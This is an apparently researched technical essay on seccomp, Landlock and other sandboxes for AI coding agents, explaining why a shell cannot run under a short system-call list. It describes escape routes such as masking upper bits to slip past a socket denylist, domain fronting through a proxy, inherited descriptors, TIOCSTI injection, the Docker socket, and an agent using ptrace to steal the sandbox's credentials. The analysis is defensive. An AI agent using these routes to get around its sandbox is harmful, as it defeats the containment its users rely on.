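The two studies also suggest that the length of a derived list depends heavily on the tool used to derive it. None of the 100 programs was permitted more than 99 calls, so the 80 utilities must have averaged at least 84. Working from compiled code, Canella and colleagues derived lists of only 32 to 39 calls for their ten utilities. The programs and libraries were not identical, but this is a large difference for such simple programs.

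### Changing the list as the program runs

A server can often do without some calls once it has started, as Nginx can with `clone`, and can then install a stricter filter.

Rajagopalan and colleagues automated this in 2023 for six servers. Their tool, SysPart, runs a server with a simple workload and finds the loop in which each thread spends most of its time. It then lists the system calls the server can reach from there and inserts the filter just before the loop begins.

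The lists for the main loop had 85 to 104 calls, with an average of 94. Lists that also covered the start-up phase, from the beginning of the program's main function, averaged about 100, so leaving out that phase removed only about six calls on average and none for the web server Apache. Function pointers were again the main reason. Of the 103 calls permitted in the main loop of Bind, which looks up internet addresses, 102 were reachable from functions that the program might call through a pointer.

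Dividing a program into phases also creates new ways to break it. An older tool, TSP, derived a filter for the part of Bind that serves requests but did not account for the code that runs afterward. When Bind shut down, its cleanup code called `epoll_ctl`, and the filter killed the process before it finished shutting down.

Rajagopalan and colleagues also found that changing a program's configuration can make its list incomplete. Apache needed 14 more system calls when they turned on its encryption module, and Nginx needed 20 more with an image module. Compiler settings could also affect which calls were listed. The list for Memcached, which stores data in memory for other programs, had 85 calls when they compiled it with optimization and 98 without, because the unoptimized version contained more code that the tool could not rule out.

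*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, August 2026) takes this approach further. It can switch filters several times during a run, separately for each thread. A developer names the functions at which a new phase begins, and SysComb detects when those functions run by using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It requires no changes to the application or the kernel.

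The researchers tested SysComb on nine servers, including Apache, Nginx, MySQL and Redis. They recorded each server's calls while running its test suite, and divided its work into four phases. They then compared two kinds of filter with a single list for the whole run. The first can only become stricter, like a seccomp filter, so an early phase must permit everything that a later phase will need. The second gives each phase its own list, which may permit calls that the previous phase did not. The table shows the average reduction in permitted calls:

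| Phase | Filters that only become stricter | A separate list for each phase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0% | 35% |
| Waiting for connections | 12% | 48% |
| Serving a request | 21% | 22% |
| Shutting down | 76% | 76% |

Separate lists help most before the server has received a request. While the server is handling a request, which an attacker may have sent, they permit almost as many calls as the stricter-only filters do. Separate lists also create a risk that an attacker will jump into a phase with more permissions, so SysComb permits only phase changes that occurred in the recordings.

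For 17 of 45 kernel vulnerabilities, the serving-phase filter protected more of the nine servers than a single list did. It also blocked an average of 98 more of the 535 attack programs that the researchers examined.

To check that the recordings had captured the calls the servers needed, Rossi and colleagues reran the test suites with the derived filters applied through Minijail, a sandboxing tool from Google. Every server passed without errors. Because the same tests had produced the lists, this result mainly confirms that SysComb had recorded their calls correctly. The suites covered 79 percent of the code on average, and the check cannot show how the filters would affect the rest.

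### What these methods assume

All four studies start with a specific program that someone can analyze or run before filtering its system calls. They assume the program will later run largely unchanged, with the same libraries and a similar configuration. If an administrator enables a new module or installs a different C library, someone may have to derive the list again.

They also treat the program's normal behavior as acceptable. Canella and colleagues state that the program may contain exploitable bugs but is not itself malicious. Their tool permits whatever the program normally does, so if the program had been written to steal files, the tool would permit the calls it used to steal them.

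Programs in languages such as Python and JavaScript are harder to handle. SysComb looks for phase changes in compiled code, which for these programs is the interpreter that runs the script. Rossi and colleagues write that a developer could mark points inside the interpreter instead, but would need to know how it works internally.

The static tools also need a list of the other programs that the program will start. Canella and colleagues assume it starts none, and rely on recordings if it does. Rajagopalan and colleagues met the problem in Apache and Lighttpd, two web servers that can start the shell `/bin/sh` to run scripts that generate web pages. Their analysis could identify the shell but not the programs the shell would run, so they let the user name those programs, and SysPart analyzes each one and adds its calls to the list. That is reasonable for a web server, whose administrator usually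 knows which scripts are installed.

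## Why a shell's list cannot stay short

A coding agent chooses each command after reading the output of the last one, so its user can't list in advance what its shell will run, as the administrator of a web server usually can. Some of the programs the agent runs don't exist when the session begins.

### The argument

The argument against a short list for a shell has three premises:

1. A seccomp filter applies to a process and everything that process starts, and nobody can loosen it afterward.
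2. A program fails, or loses some function, if the filter refuses a call it needs.
3. When a coding agent starts a shell, nobody knows which programs the shell will go on to start.

By the first two premises, a filter on a shell must permit every call that any program in the process tree needs. Its list must therefore be at least as long as the longest list needed by any one program, and adding a program can lengthen the list but never shorten it. By the third premise, nobody can work out the full list in advance, so no short list is sure to be enough.

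Many sessions would probably run without trouble under a fairly short list. But nobody can tell beforehand which ones, and a programmer whose builds keep failing for obscure reasons may turn the sandbox off.

Giving each program or command its own filter seems to get around this argument only if a program's name determines what it will do. The shell could start git, for example, under an additional, stricter filter, though the shell's own filter would still have to be wide. The agent's software, which runs outside the sandbox, could also choose a different filter for each command. But git starts other programs, which is why `git diff` and `git log` failed under the filters that Canella and colleagues derived. Git's filter would also have to cover whatever is run by hooks, the scripts that users can attach to events such as a commit. The command `npm test` is even less informative, since it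 means only "run whatever this project has defined as its tests".

The other way is to derive each program's list of calls from its code before running it. A derived list might protect the kernel from a harmless program that an attacker later takes over. But if the program is malicious from the start, the list will permit whatever the program's author wrote it to do.

### One session, step by step

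Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application partly written in a compiled language. The agent downloads the project, installs its dependencies, compiles it and runs its tests. It then examines a crash in a debugger and checks the repaired page in a browser.

The download uses `git clone`, which creates a directory, fills it with files and connects to a server. That requires `mkdir`, `openat`, `socket` and `connect`, and a renderer gets an error from each of them. If the project's address uses the SSH protocol, git also starts a separate program, `ssh`, which requires `execve`. Wiesen used this to keep git off the network in an early version of the Codex sandbox for Windows, which set a variable that replaced `ssh` with a command that exited immediately.

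Next, the agent installs the packages with npm, which needs the same calls to download and save them. It typically also uses `symlink` to link to the commands that packages provide and `chmod` to mark files as executable, neither of which a renderer can do. The larger difficulty is that a package can include a script that runs during installation. The script might compile some C++ or download a finished program, and neither the user nor the agent's developers may have heard of the person who wrote it. One package can also bring in hundreds of others. The source code of ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, gives this sort of uncertainty as the reason for choosing a denylist, describing the system calls that compilers, language runtimes and other tools need as "unpredictable".

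Compiling the project means starting more programs. A compiler such as GCC runs an assembler and a linker as separate processes, and it writes temporary files that it later deletes with `unlink`. In a renderer, the calls for all of this return errors. Development tools can also need calls that a filter's developers didn't expect. In August 2025, OpenAI's developers changed Codex's Linux filter so that `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common mistakes, could run in the sandbox. The change history in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) shows that they had to permit `socketpair` for local sockets and fix the handling of `recvfrom`. Chromium's renderers can make both calls, although their filter is much stricter overall than Codex's was.

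The tests start the application as a server on the user's own machine and send it requests. To receive them, the server has to create a socket (`socket`), attach it to a port (`bind`) and wait for connections (`listen`). *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a tutorial for the container management system Kubernetes, includes these three calls in its list for a small server, along with `openat` and `execve`. A renderer can't make any of the five. The tutorial can give a precise list because it deals with one known server. In the agent's session, the same filter also has to cover the test runner and anything else the tests start.

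One test crashes, so the agent runs the program in a debugger. A debugger on Linux uses `ptrace` to stop the program and read its memory, but a renderer crashes if it makes this call. There are good reasons to block it for an agent too. According to comments in ai-jail's source, an agent could use `ptrace` to attach to the sandbox's own process and steal credentials. But finding out why a program crashes is ordinary programming work, so it is hard to accept the comments' claim that the calls ai-jail always blocks, including `ptrace`, have "no legitimate use" for coding agents.

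Docker's developers ran into a similar conflict in 2016. Some users had explicitly given a container the privilege to use `ptrace`, but Docker's filter still blocked the call. According to a change description in Co-op Cloud's copy of the project's history, these users would "probably disable seccomp" altogether. The developers therefore made the filter depend on the privileges the user had granted.

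Finally, the agent opens the repaired page in Chromium, which builds a sandbox for its own renderers. To do this, Chromium has to create new namespaces with `clone` or `unshare`, change the root directory with `chroot`, and install a filter with `seccomp` or `prctl`. A renderer cannot use these calls for those purposes. Inside an agent's seccomp sandbox, Chromium's `chrome-sandbox` helper cannot do this setup, because `no_new_privs` normally keeps it from gaining administrator rights. Chromium then needs a user namespace, which lets an ordinary user create the other kinds of namespace. If the agent's sandbox blocks that too, Chromium either runs without its usual sandbox or does not run.

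It is hard to do much programming without the first four steps, which already require the calls for opening files, using the network and starting programs. An agent's developers could reasonably leave out the calls for debuggers and browsers, since many sessions use neither.

### Docker's general-purpose list

A good objection to this argument is that very different programs often make much the same system calls, partly because most of them use the same C library. The union of their calls should therefore grow more and more slowly as programs join the process tree. A developer could then permit the few hundred calls that ordinary software uses and refuse the rest, without knowing which programs will run.

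For years, Docker has used an allowlist as its default seccomp profile, the set of system-call rules it applies to a container unless the user chooses another. The profile returns an error for unlisted calls and permits a few calls only with certain arguments.

Docker's profile permits an estimated 300 of the roughly 370 system calls on a current x86-64 machine, or about three times as many as a renderer can make. The exact number is hard to establish. Docker's documentation says that the profile disables "around 44 system calls out of 300+", but that figure may be out of date, because it also appears in an early version of the page that Co-op Cloud has preserved. An undated security checklist from ATO Pathways counts 311 permitted calls, which may include some that exist only on other types of processor. Docker's developers have also kept adding calls as the kernel gained them. A 2024 copy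 of the source at Code Climate, for example, lists `cachestat`, with a comment that it arrived in kernel 6.5.

The documentation also has a table of 55 significant calls that the profile blocks, with a reason for each. Most of them fall into a few groups:

| Why Docker blocks them | Examples |
|---|---|
| They control the whole machine | `init_module`, `kexec_load`, `reboot`, `swapon` |
| They change which files or processes a container can see | `mount`, `pivot_root`, `setns`, `unshare` |
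| They affect things that all containers share | `clock_settime`, `add_key`, `keyctl` |
| They inspect the kernel or other processes | `perf_event_open`, `kcmp`, `process_vm_readv` |
| Attackers have used them, or bugs in them, to escape from containers | `open_by_handle_at`, `io_uring_setup` |
| They are obsolete | `create_module`, `uselib`, `ustat` |

Docker blocks `clone`, `socket` and `personality` only with certain arguments, and `ptrace` only on kernels older than 4.8. According to the documentation, the kernel already requires a privilege for at least some uses of more than half of the 55 calls, and containers normally lack that privilege. So the profile is often a second barrier, which is useful if the kernel's check has a bug but blocks little that an ordinary program could otherwise do.

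Docker's list would probably be enough for the session above until the browser test, where it blocks the calls Chromium needs to create namespaces for its sandbox. Other development work also needs a longer list. For example, F30, a GitHub user, has published a version of Docker's profile that allows additional calls for building container images inside containers.

A general allowlist is therefore possible, but it is no longer narrow. It lets a program open files, make network connections and start other programs. If the user's private keys are visible inside the container, Docker's filter does not stop a malicious package from reading them and sending them away. Docker relies on other mechanisms, such as namespaces, to keep the keys out of view.

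The filter reduces the kernel attack surface, though much less than a renderer's filter does. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a bug, known as Copy Fail, in the part of the kernel that provides encryption to programs through a special kind of socket. Docker (2026) explains that any user who could create such a socket could change the kernel's copies of files in memory. Containers share those copies with the host and with each other, so an attacker in one container could affect the others. The bug was in every unpatched kernel released since 2017, and Docker's default profile permitted the socket. A renderer's filter blocks it because it allows only pairs of local sockets.

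Docker's first repair shows why a general list is hard to narrow afterward. The developers blocked this kind of socket in the `socket` call. An older call, `socketcall`, can also create sockets of any kind, and a seccomp filter cannot check which kind a program is requesting through it. The developers assumed that only old programs still used `socketcall`, so they blocked it entirely in version 29.4.2.

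This broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Programs written in Go and compiled for 32-bit PCs always use `socketcall`, as do many older programs and games, including some that run through Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux. In version 29.4.3, the developers permitted `socketcall` again and blocked the encryption sockets through AppArmor and SELinux, Linux security systems that can check what kind of socket the kernel is about to create, whichever call is used. Machines with neither system turned on still need a patched kernel.

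By June 2017, the developers had already withdrawn an attempt to block obsolete kinds of socket, also because of `socketcall`, according to Co-op Cloud's copy of the history. When they closed another route through `socketcall` in September 2026, they used AppArmor and SELinux from the start, as Docker's release notes record. Chromium's developers can check whether their own code uses a call before they remove it, but Docker's have to guess which calls other people's programs use, and sometimes find out only from complaints.

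Some sandboxes that run code do use short lists. One library permits about 40 system calls and kills the process for any other (Docs.rs). It omits `setpgid`, among other calls, on the grounds that a sandbox does not need session management (Docs.rs). But an interactive shell uses `setpgid` to group each job's processes so that the user can pause or stop them together. A list of 40 calls may suit a single interpreter that runs self-contained scripts, but it would not suit a shell used for general programming.

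### Why OpenAI rejected AppContainer

OpenAI's developers faced a similar choice on Windows, though over file and network access rather than system calls. In an account that Vaughan (2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*) dates to 13 May 2026, Wiesen describes AppContainer as attractive because Windows itself enforces the limits. But AppContainer requires applications to declare their needs in advance, and Codex runs what Wiesen calls "open-ended developer workflows".

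The third premise of the argument about system calls also applies to AppContainer. A developer who cannot say which programs will run can't list those programs' calls in seccomp or declare their needs in AppContainer.

OpenAI also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own Windows desktop. Wiesen writes that it can run almost any program, with better isolation than AppContainer. But Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools already installed, and a separate desktop would need extra setup and a way to exchange files with the real one. Windows Sandbox is also missing from the Home editions of Windows.

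The process tree was a problem again when OpenAI tried to block network access with the Windows firewall. A rule that blocks `python.exe` also blocks Python when the user runs it outside Codex, and a rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the programs that Codex starts. Wiesen wanted to restrict one process tree, whatever programs were in it, but Windows had no firewall rule for that. OpenAI therefore ran the agent's commands under a separate user account, to which a firewall rule could apply.

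Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, described its sandbox in a February 2026 post on its blog. According to the summary in Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor runs commands on Windows inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows, while it works on better native support. This is consistent with Wiesen's view that Windows lacked a suitable mechanism, though it is weak evidence about AppContainer in particular. By early June, Microsoft had published the source code of its own sandbox, MXC, which runs untrusted code, including the output of language models (Holmwood, 2026).

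Wiesen's account explains a product decision and does not include tests of which programs fail in AppContainer. Landstrip, a project that did choose AppContainer for coding agents, provides some independent evidence. Its documentation describes a second Windows mode, based on restricted user accounts, for software that cannot start in AppContainer. The example it gives is Git Bash, the shell that comes with Git for Windows.

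### Landstrip and the browser tab

On Linux, Landstrip, a sandbox for coding agents, uses Landlock and seccomp and needs no container. Jarkko Sakkinen, the Linux kernel developer who wrote it, thinks a coding agent is rather like a web browser and that its sandbox should be designed like a browser tab's. If this comparison holds in detail, the renderer and the shell may be less different than the argument implies.

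The user gives Landstrip a policy and a command, such as `cargo test`, which compiles and tests a Rust project. In an example from Sakkinen, the policy lets the command write to the project directory, except for its git hooks, and to the Rust package manager's directory. It also blocks reads of the user's SSH directory, except for one configuration file. The command succeeded under this policy, but the project contained no tests and the run took a few hundredths of a second, so it is only weak evidence that ordinary development work runs smoothly.

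What Landstrip takes from the browser is the broker, which it builds on the seccomp result that notifies a supervisor. Suppose a program in the sandbox calls `connect`. In Landstrip's source code for version 0.16.4, the call is handled as follows:

1. The kernel pauses the call and notifies Landstrip's supervisor process.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory and obtains its own descriptor for the program's socket.
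3. It checks the address against the policy. For ordinary internet connections, the address must be on the same machine and the port must be one that the policy lists.
4. If the address passes, the supervisor makes the connection itself and reports success to the program. Otherwise, the program gets an error.

The supervisor handles files somewhat differently. When a program calls `openat`, the supervisor reads the path and checks it against the policy. If the policy permits access, the supervisor tells the kernel to continue the call, and the program opens the file itself. If not, the supervisor can refuse the call or hold it while the agent's software decides, perhaps after asking the user. The code also lets the supervisor prepare to open the file for the program if access is approved. This is close to what Firefox's broker does, and programs need no changes to use it.

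Unlike a browser's short allowlist, Landstrip's filter permits every system call it has no rule for. When the policy turns on all its checks, the filter has rules for 32 calls. It refuses certain kinds of socket in `socket` and `socketpair`, and sends the other 30 calls to the supervisor: `bind`, `connect`, `openat`, `openat2` and 26 calls that change files or directories, such as `rename` and `chmod`. On a kernel with about 370 calls, that leaves almost 340 that the filter doesn't restrict, including `ptrace` and the calls for `io_uring`. The kernel's usual privilege checks and Landlock's rules still apply to these calls, but a program can reach far more kernel code than a renderer can.

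Landstrip's filter also could not have been as strict as a renderer's, because it has to permit `execve`. Landstrip installs the filter first and then calls `execve` to run the program the user named. Chromium's renderer is already running when it receives its filter and has no other program to start.

File access differs in a similar way between the two designs. According to Chromium's documentation, a renderer on Windows has so few rights that the main browser process must obtain almost everything the renderer uses and pass it over. Landstrip leaves most of this access with the program. On Linux and macOS, a program can read any file its user can, except on paths the policy forbids, and can write freely in the permitted directories. A compiler could in principle ask another process for every header file, but Landstrip mostly intervenes only to enforce exceptions.

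The list of supervised calls has grown as Sakkinen has added finer rules. Sakkinen announced version 0.3.0 with a supervisor that handled only `bind` and `connect`, while Landlock handled files. Because Landlock rules grant access to directories, Landstrip had to enforce a ban by searching the project at launch and granting access only to what was not banned. The documentation for version 0.6.0 warns that this reflects the files that existed at launch. On Linux and macOS, current versions check the bans on each access, so a rule against writing to any file named `.env` also covers one that the agent creates later. The supervisor also covers ten calls that the source code marks as having no Landlock backup, including those that change a file's permissions or owner.

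Sakkinen's comparison with a browser tab therefore helps in deciding how a sandboxed program should ask for access, but it does not produce a short list of system calls. Sakkinen also doesn't treat Landstrip as a complete defense. The same discussion recommends using it mainly to protect files in the home directory, and running it inside a container whose system files the user can throw away. For that container, Sakkinen recommends gVisor, a Google program that handles many system calls itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. Chromium, by contrast, relies heavily on the renderer's own filter to keep hostile code away from the kernel.

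## What a system-call filter cannot tell apart

Even if a developer managed to list every system call that a coding agent's session will need, the list would have to include `openat`, because a compiler uses it to open source files. A malicious package could then use `openat` to open the user's private SSH key, which lets anyone who has it log in to servers as the user, and the filter would permit that too.

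A seccomp filter can enforce a rule about an operation, such as "this process may not open files". The kernel doesn't give it the information it would need to enforce a rule about a particular object, such as "this process may not open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`".

### The 64 bytes a filter receives

For each system call, the kernel gives the filter a record of 64 bytes, whose layout is in the manual page *seccomp(2)*. Say a program reads several files in turn and copies each path into the same piece of memory before opening the file. With made-up addresses, the records for a source file and for the key look like this:

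| Field | Size | Opening `src/main.rs` | Opening the SSH key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call number | 4 bytes | 257 (`openat`) | 257 (`openat`) |
| Architecture | 4 bytes | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| Instruction pointer | 8 bytes | `0x7f21c0b1a5d4` | `0x7f21c0b1a5d4` |
| Argument 1: directory to start from | 8 bytes | −100 (the current one) | −100 (the current one) |
| Argument 2: address of the path | 8 bytes | `0x55d0e3a412a0` | `0x55d0e3a412a0` |
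| Argument 3: flags | 8 bytes | 0 (read only) | 0 (read only) |
| Argument 4: permissions for a new file | 8 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Arguments 5 and 6 | 16 bytes | unused | unused |

The two records are identical even though the paths differ. As with `fstatat`, the filter gets only a pointer to the path (its address in memory), and a seccomp filter cannot follow pointers.

The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it protects filters from a race condition that affected earlier tools. Threads of one process share memory, so while one thread tries to open `src/main.rs`, another could wait for the check to finish and then overwrite the path with the key's path. The kernel would then open the key, even though the path that passed the check was the source file's. Another thread cannot change the numbers in the record after the check, so this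 race does not affect them.

Even if the filter could read the path, the path alone would not identify the file. `src/main.rs` might be a symbolic link to the key, and the file it refers to depends on the current directory. The kernel resolves the path while carrying out the call, after the filter has run.

The other fields do not help much. The flags show whether a file is being opened for reading or writing, so a filter could block all writes, but it could not block only those outside the workspace. The newer call `openat2` passes its flags through a pointer, so the filter cannot read them. The instruction pointer shows which code made the call, but here the same library function opened both files. Once a file is open, the program passes `read` a descriptor such as 3, and the filter has no record of which file that is.

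### Connecting to a server

`connect` has the same problem. Its arguments are a descriptor, a pointer to a structure containing the destination, and the structure's length. When a test runner connects to a web application on the user's own machine, the filter might receive the descriptor 5, an address in memory and the length 16. When a malicious script connects to a stranger's server to send the SSH key, the filter can receive the same three values. The length shows only that both are probably ordinary IPv4 connections.

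`socket`, which a program calls before `connect`, is easier to check because its first argument is a plain number that gives the address family (1 for local sockets, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6). A filter can therefore permit local sockets and refuse internet sockets, but it has to refuse all internet sockets or none.

The filter receives all 64 bits of each argument, but the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of the address family passed to `socket`. If a denylist compares the whole argument with 2, the value for IPv4, a program can set one of the upper bits and still get an IPv4 socket.

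### What this costs a renderer and a shell

A filter's inability to tell files apart matters little for a renderer, because developers can forbid the renderer from opening any. Other processes decide which files it gets, such as fonts, using ordinary code that can read the whole request. The filter permits `read` on any descriptor, which is reasonable when those processes control which descriptors the renderer has.

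In a shell, useful and harmful actions use the same calls:

| Useful action | Harmful action | Calls they share |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler reads a source file | A package reads the SSH key | `openat`, `read` |
| npm downloads a library | A package uploads the key | `socket`, `connect`, `write` |
| A build deletes its old output | A script deletes the user's photographs | `unlinkat` |
| A compiler saves a finished program | A package replaces a program the user often runs | `openat`, `write`, `rename` |
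| The shell starts a test runner | The shell starts a program a stranger wrote | `execve` |

If the filter refuses the calls in any row, it stops both actions in that row. A longer or more accurate list of system calls doesn't change this. Rules that separate the two actions have to name files and destinations, so something other than the filter has to enforce them.

### Mount namespaces

Bubblewrap can use a mount namespace, which gives a process its own view of the file system, to hide the SSH directory and make everything outside the workspace read-only. A program that tries to open an SSH key there then gets the same error as for any missing file. A symbolic link doesn't get around this, because the kernel follows the link within that same view.

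A mount namespace makes each path roughly either hidden, read-only or writable. It cannot let a program add files to a directory but forbid it to delete them. Protecting files that do not exist yet is also awkward, because bubblewrap protects a path by mounting something there when the sandbox starts.

Mount namespaces aren't available everywhere. Like Chromium's sandbox, bubblewrap usually needs a user namespace first, and on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops it from creating one. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes instructions for adding an exception. Such restrictions exist for good reasons. According to *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, a July 2026 proposal to the kernel's developers, advisories about several of that year's security bugs recommended temporarily turning off user namespaces for ordinary users.

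### Landlock

Landlock checks a file after the kernel has found it, so it checks the right file even when the path is relative or contains a symbolic link. A program first lists the kinds of access to control, such as reading or creating files, then adds rules that permit them under particular directories. Landlock refuses a listed kind of access wherever no rule permits it. It leaves unlisted kinds unrestricted, so a kernel update that adds new kinds of access does not break existing programs. In filter terms, Landlock combines an allowlist of objects with something like a denylist of operations.

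Its reach has grown with each version of its interface:

| Version | What the rules could newly cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Moving files between directories |
| 3 | Cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 5 | `ioctl` requests to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and local sockets that have no path |
| 9 | Local sockets that have a path |
| 10 | UDP ports |
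| 12 | Types of namespace, and individual administrator privileges |

Landlock version 1 came with Linux 5.13, and version 6 with Linux 6.12. Versions 7, 8 and 11 changed how programs log refusals and apply the rules. The October 2026 edition of the user guide, Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), includes version 12, while the June edition stopped at version 10. Many machines run older kernels, so a sandbox has to check which version the kernel supports and either do without the newer rules or refuse to start.

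Version 12 of Landlock can also block a new namespace while still letting programs use `clone3` to create threads, which seccomp cannot do. Landlock makes its check when the kernel is about to create the namespace, after the kernel has read the flags of `clone3`.

Salaün warns that Landlock cannot yet restrict `stat`, `chmod`, `chown` and several other file-related calls. If a sandbox uses Landlock to deny all access to the SSH directory, a program in the sandbox could still use `stat` to find out whether the key exists and how large it is. It could also use `chmod` to change the key's permissions, since the program runs as the user who owns the file. The program still could not read the key, but other users of the machine might be able to.

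A Landlock rule for a directory also applies to everything below it. Landlock permits access to a file if any rule for the file or a directory above it permits it, so a later rule cannot revoke access to part of a permitted directory. Early versions of Landstrip therefore had to search the project at launch.

Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses. Port 443 is the usual port for secure websites, so a rule that permits it permits connections to nearly all of them, including an attacker's. Salaün gives the example of a program that only needs to look up internet names. It needs three rules: one for TCP connections to port 53, one for sending UDP messages to port 53, and one that lets the kernel choose a local UDP port. These rules do not limit the program to the user's own name server, so it could send the key to any machine that listens on port 53.

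A sandbox can combine Landlock with a mount namespace, but a process can no longer mount anything once Landlock restricts its file access. Bubblewrap therefore has to build its view of the files before the restriction takes effect.

### Seatbelt

Seatbelt on macOS can express exceptions that are difficult in Landlock. A profile can allow writing anywhere in the workspace except in one directory. It can also use a pattern to deny writing to any file called `.env`, including one created later. For the network, a profile can limit programs to certain ports on the user's own machine. But it cannot specify a particular remote server, so macOS needs another way to separate a package registry from an attacker's server.

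### A proxy for host names

People usually want a rule such as "the agent may connect to `registry.npmjs.org`". The kernel cannot enforce this directly, because a program looks up the host name first and then passes `connect` the resulting numeric address, not the name.

A list of permitted addresses is a poor substitute for a list of permitted names, because large hosting companies serve many websites from the same addresses and a site's addresses can change. Wang and Zheng (2026), who describe their Linux sandbox for agents' code in *Sandlock*, point out that a program allowed to contact a legitimate service may also be able to reach an attacker's service at the same address. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result, so an attacker cannot get around the rule by later changing the address a permitted name leads to. But the list cannot contain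 patterns such as "any name ending in `example.com`", because Sandlock has to look up each name in advance.

A proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside, and it can work with domain names directly. The sandbox blocks every other route to the internet. To download a package, npm sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443. The proxy checks the name, makes the connection and passes data in both directions. Programs that do not support proxies fail to connect.

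Claude Code's proxy works this way, and its documentation describes two weaknesses. The first is that a permitted domain name may cover too much. If the list includes `github.com`, a program can download the user's project, but it can also upload the SSH key to an attacker's project.

The other weakness is that the proxy has to rely on the name the program gives it, because it does not read the encrypted traffic that follows. A malicious program could name a permitted site and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different site hosted on the same servers. This is called domain fronting, and whether it works depends on the hosting company.

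A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the site and tell a download from an upload. This works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's own security certificate, and the proxy can then read any passwords they send.

### A file that was already open

Rules about objects mostly take effect when a program opens the object. Landlock checks read and write permission when the program calls `openat`, not at each later `read` or `write`. It does not restrict the use of files that were already open when the sandbox started.

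Suppose the agent's software opens a file of passwords and starts a sandboxed shell before closing the file. The shell inherits the open file descriptor, so a program in the sandbox can read the passwords through it, even though Landlock would refuse to open the same file by name. The access is accidental here, but Chromium relies on the same behavior when it passes a font to a renderer.

An inherited directory descriptor can be worse, because a program can pass it to `openat` as the starting point and reach files that its mount namespace was supposed to hide. Landlock handles this case better because it treats opening a file in that directory as a new request. The usual precaution is to close every descriptor the shell does not need before starting it.

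A shell normally keeps at least three file descriptors open, for input, output and error messages, and these often lead to the user's terminal. On older Linux systems, a sandboxed program could use an `ioctl` request called `TIOCSTI` to insert a command into the terminal's input as if the user had typed it, and the user's own shell would then run it outside the sandbox. A seccomp filter can block this request because the request number is a plain argument. Landlock's `ioctl` rule doesn't cover a terminal that is already open, since it applies only to devices the program opens after the rule takes effect. Modern kernels normally require an administrator privilege for `TIOCSTI`, although the system's owner can change that.

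### A local socket to a privileged service

Docker runs a service with administrator rights that accepts commands through a local socket at `/var/run/docker.sock`. If a sandboxed program can connect to that socket, it can make Docker start a container with access to the whole disk. Because the Docker service starts the container, it isn't part of the shell's process tree and none of the sandbox's limits apply to it.

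A seccomp filter can block all local sockets, but many ordinary programs need them. It cannot block only Docker's socket, because the path is passed through a pointer that the filter cannot follow. A mount namespace can hide the socket, but programs can still connect to it if its file system is only made read-only. Landlock could not restrict sockets with a path until version 9, which includes the change that Noack proposed in *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock* (2026). It can now block connections to services outside the sandbox while letting programs inside connect to each other.

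All these rules control only whether a program may connect. They cannot permit a harmless request to Docker, such as listing the running containers, while refusing a dangerous one. Only Docker, or a proxy that parses its requests, could do that. The same limit applies to the SSH agent, a service that holds a user's keys and uses them on request. A program with access to its socket cannot copy the private key, but it can log in to the user's servers for as long as the connection lasts.

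### Git's own directory

Git keeps a project's history and settings in the workspace's `.git` directory. To make a commit, git has to write there. It stores the new versions of the files in `.git/objects`, records the latest commit under `.git/refs`, and replaces `.git/index`, its list of the files it tracks.

Some other files in `.git`, including hooks such as `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, can make commands run later. An entry in `.git/config` can name a program for git to run when someone types `git status`. If a malicious package writes a hook or an entry like this, the command may not run until the user next uses git in an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox.

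The hooks are fairly easy to protect, because git rarely writes to the hooks directory after setting up the project. Seatbelt can deny writes there, and bubblewrap can make the directory read-only. Protecting the hooks is harder with Landlock. Git replaces `.git/index` by creating a temporary file in `.git` and renaming it, and a Landlock rule that permits this in `.git` also permits it in every subdirectory, including the hooks directory.

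`.git/config` is harder to protect because git has ordinary reasons to write to it, such as when a user adds the address of a server. A sandbox that makes the file read-only breaks the git commands that change it. The sandbox also has to stop programs from renaming the whole `.git` directory and putting a new one in its place. If the file is writable, a rule about files cannot distinguish a harmless setting from one that starts a program, since both are text in the same file.

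The project's own files raise the same difficulty. An agent asked to fix `src/main.rs` must be able to write to that file, and the user will probably compile and run the result, often outside the sandbox. No rule about system calls or paths can distinguish code that is safe to run from code that isn't.

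## The rules coding agents enforce instead

OpenAI's Codex has one of the more thorough sandboxes among coding agents, and its source code is public. On Linux, bubblewrap controls which files a command can read and write, and a seccomp denylist filter helps keep the command off the network.

### Codex's seccomp filter

In early 2026, the filter refused 17 system calls whatever their arguments:

- Thirteen calls that work with sockets: `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `accept4`, `shutdown`, `sendto`, `sendmmsg`, `recvmmsg`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt`, `getsockname` and `getpeername`.
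- `ptrace`, which debuggers need.
- The three calls for `io_uring`.

OpenAI's denylist also contained a small allowlist, which limited `socket` and `socketpair` to local sockets. This rule therefore blocks the encryption sockets behind the Copy Fail bug, at least for 64-bit programs, even though nobody had disclosed that bug when the developers wrote the rule.

A program can create a local socket with `socket` but can't do much with it, because the filter refuses `connect`, `bind` and `listen` for every kind of socket. This keeps programs away from Docker's service, but it also stops some harmless work. For example, the test server in the session described earlier would get an error from `bind` under Codex's default settings. `socketpair` is more useful, because it creates two connected sockets and the program can share one with a process it starts.

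*zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, a sandbox library that reuses Codex's code, has a later version of the filter. It refuses two more calls, `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, which read and change another process's memory. That version restricts 21 of the roughly 370 system calls, counting `socket` and `socketpair`, and leaves about 350 alone. A renderer can make only 103. The table compares their answers for eight calls:

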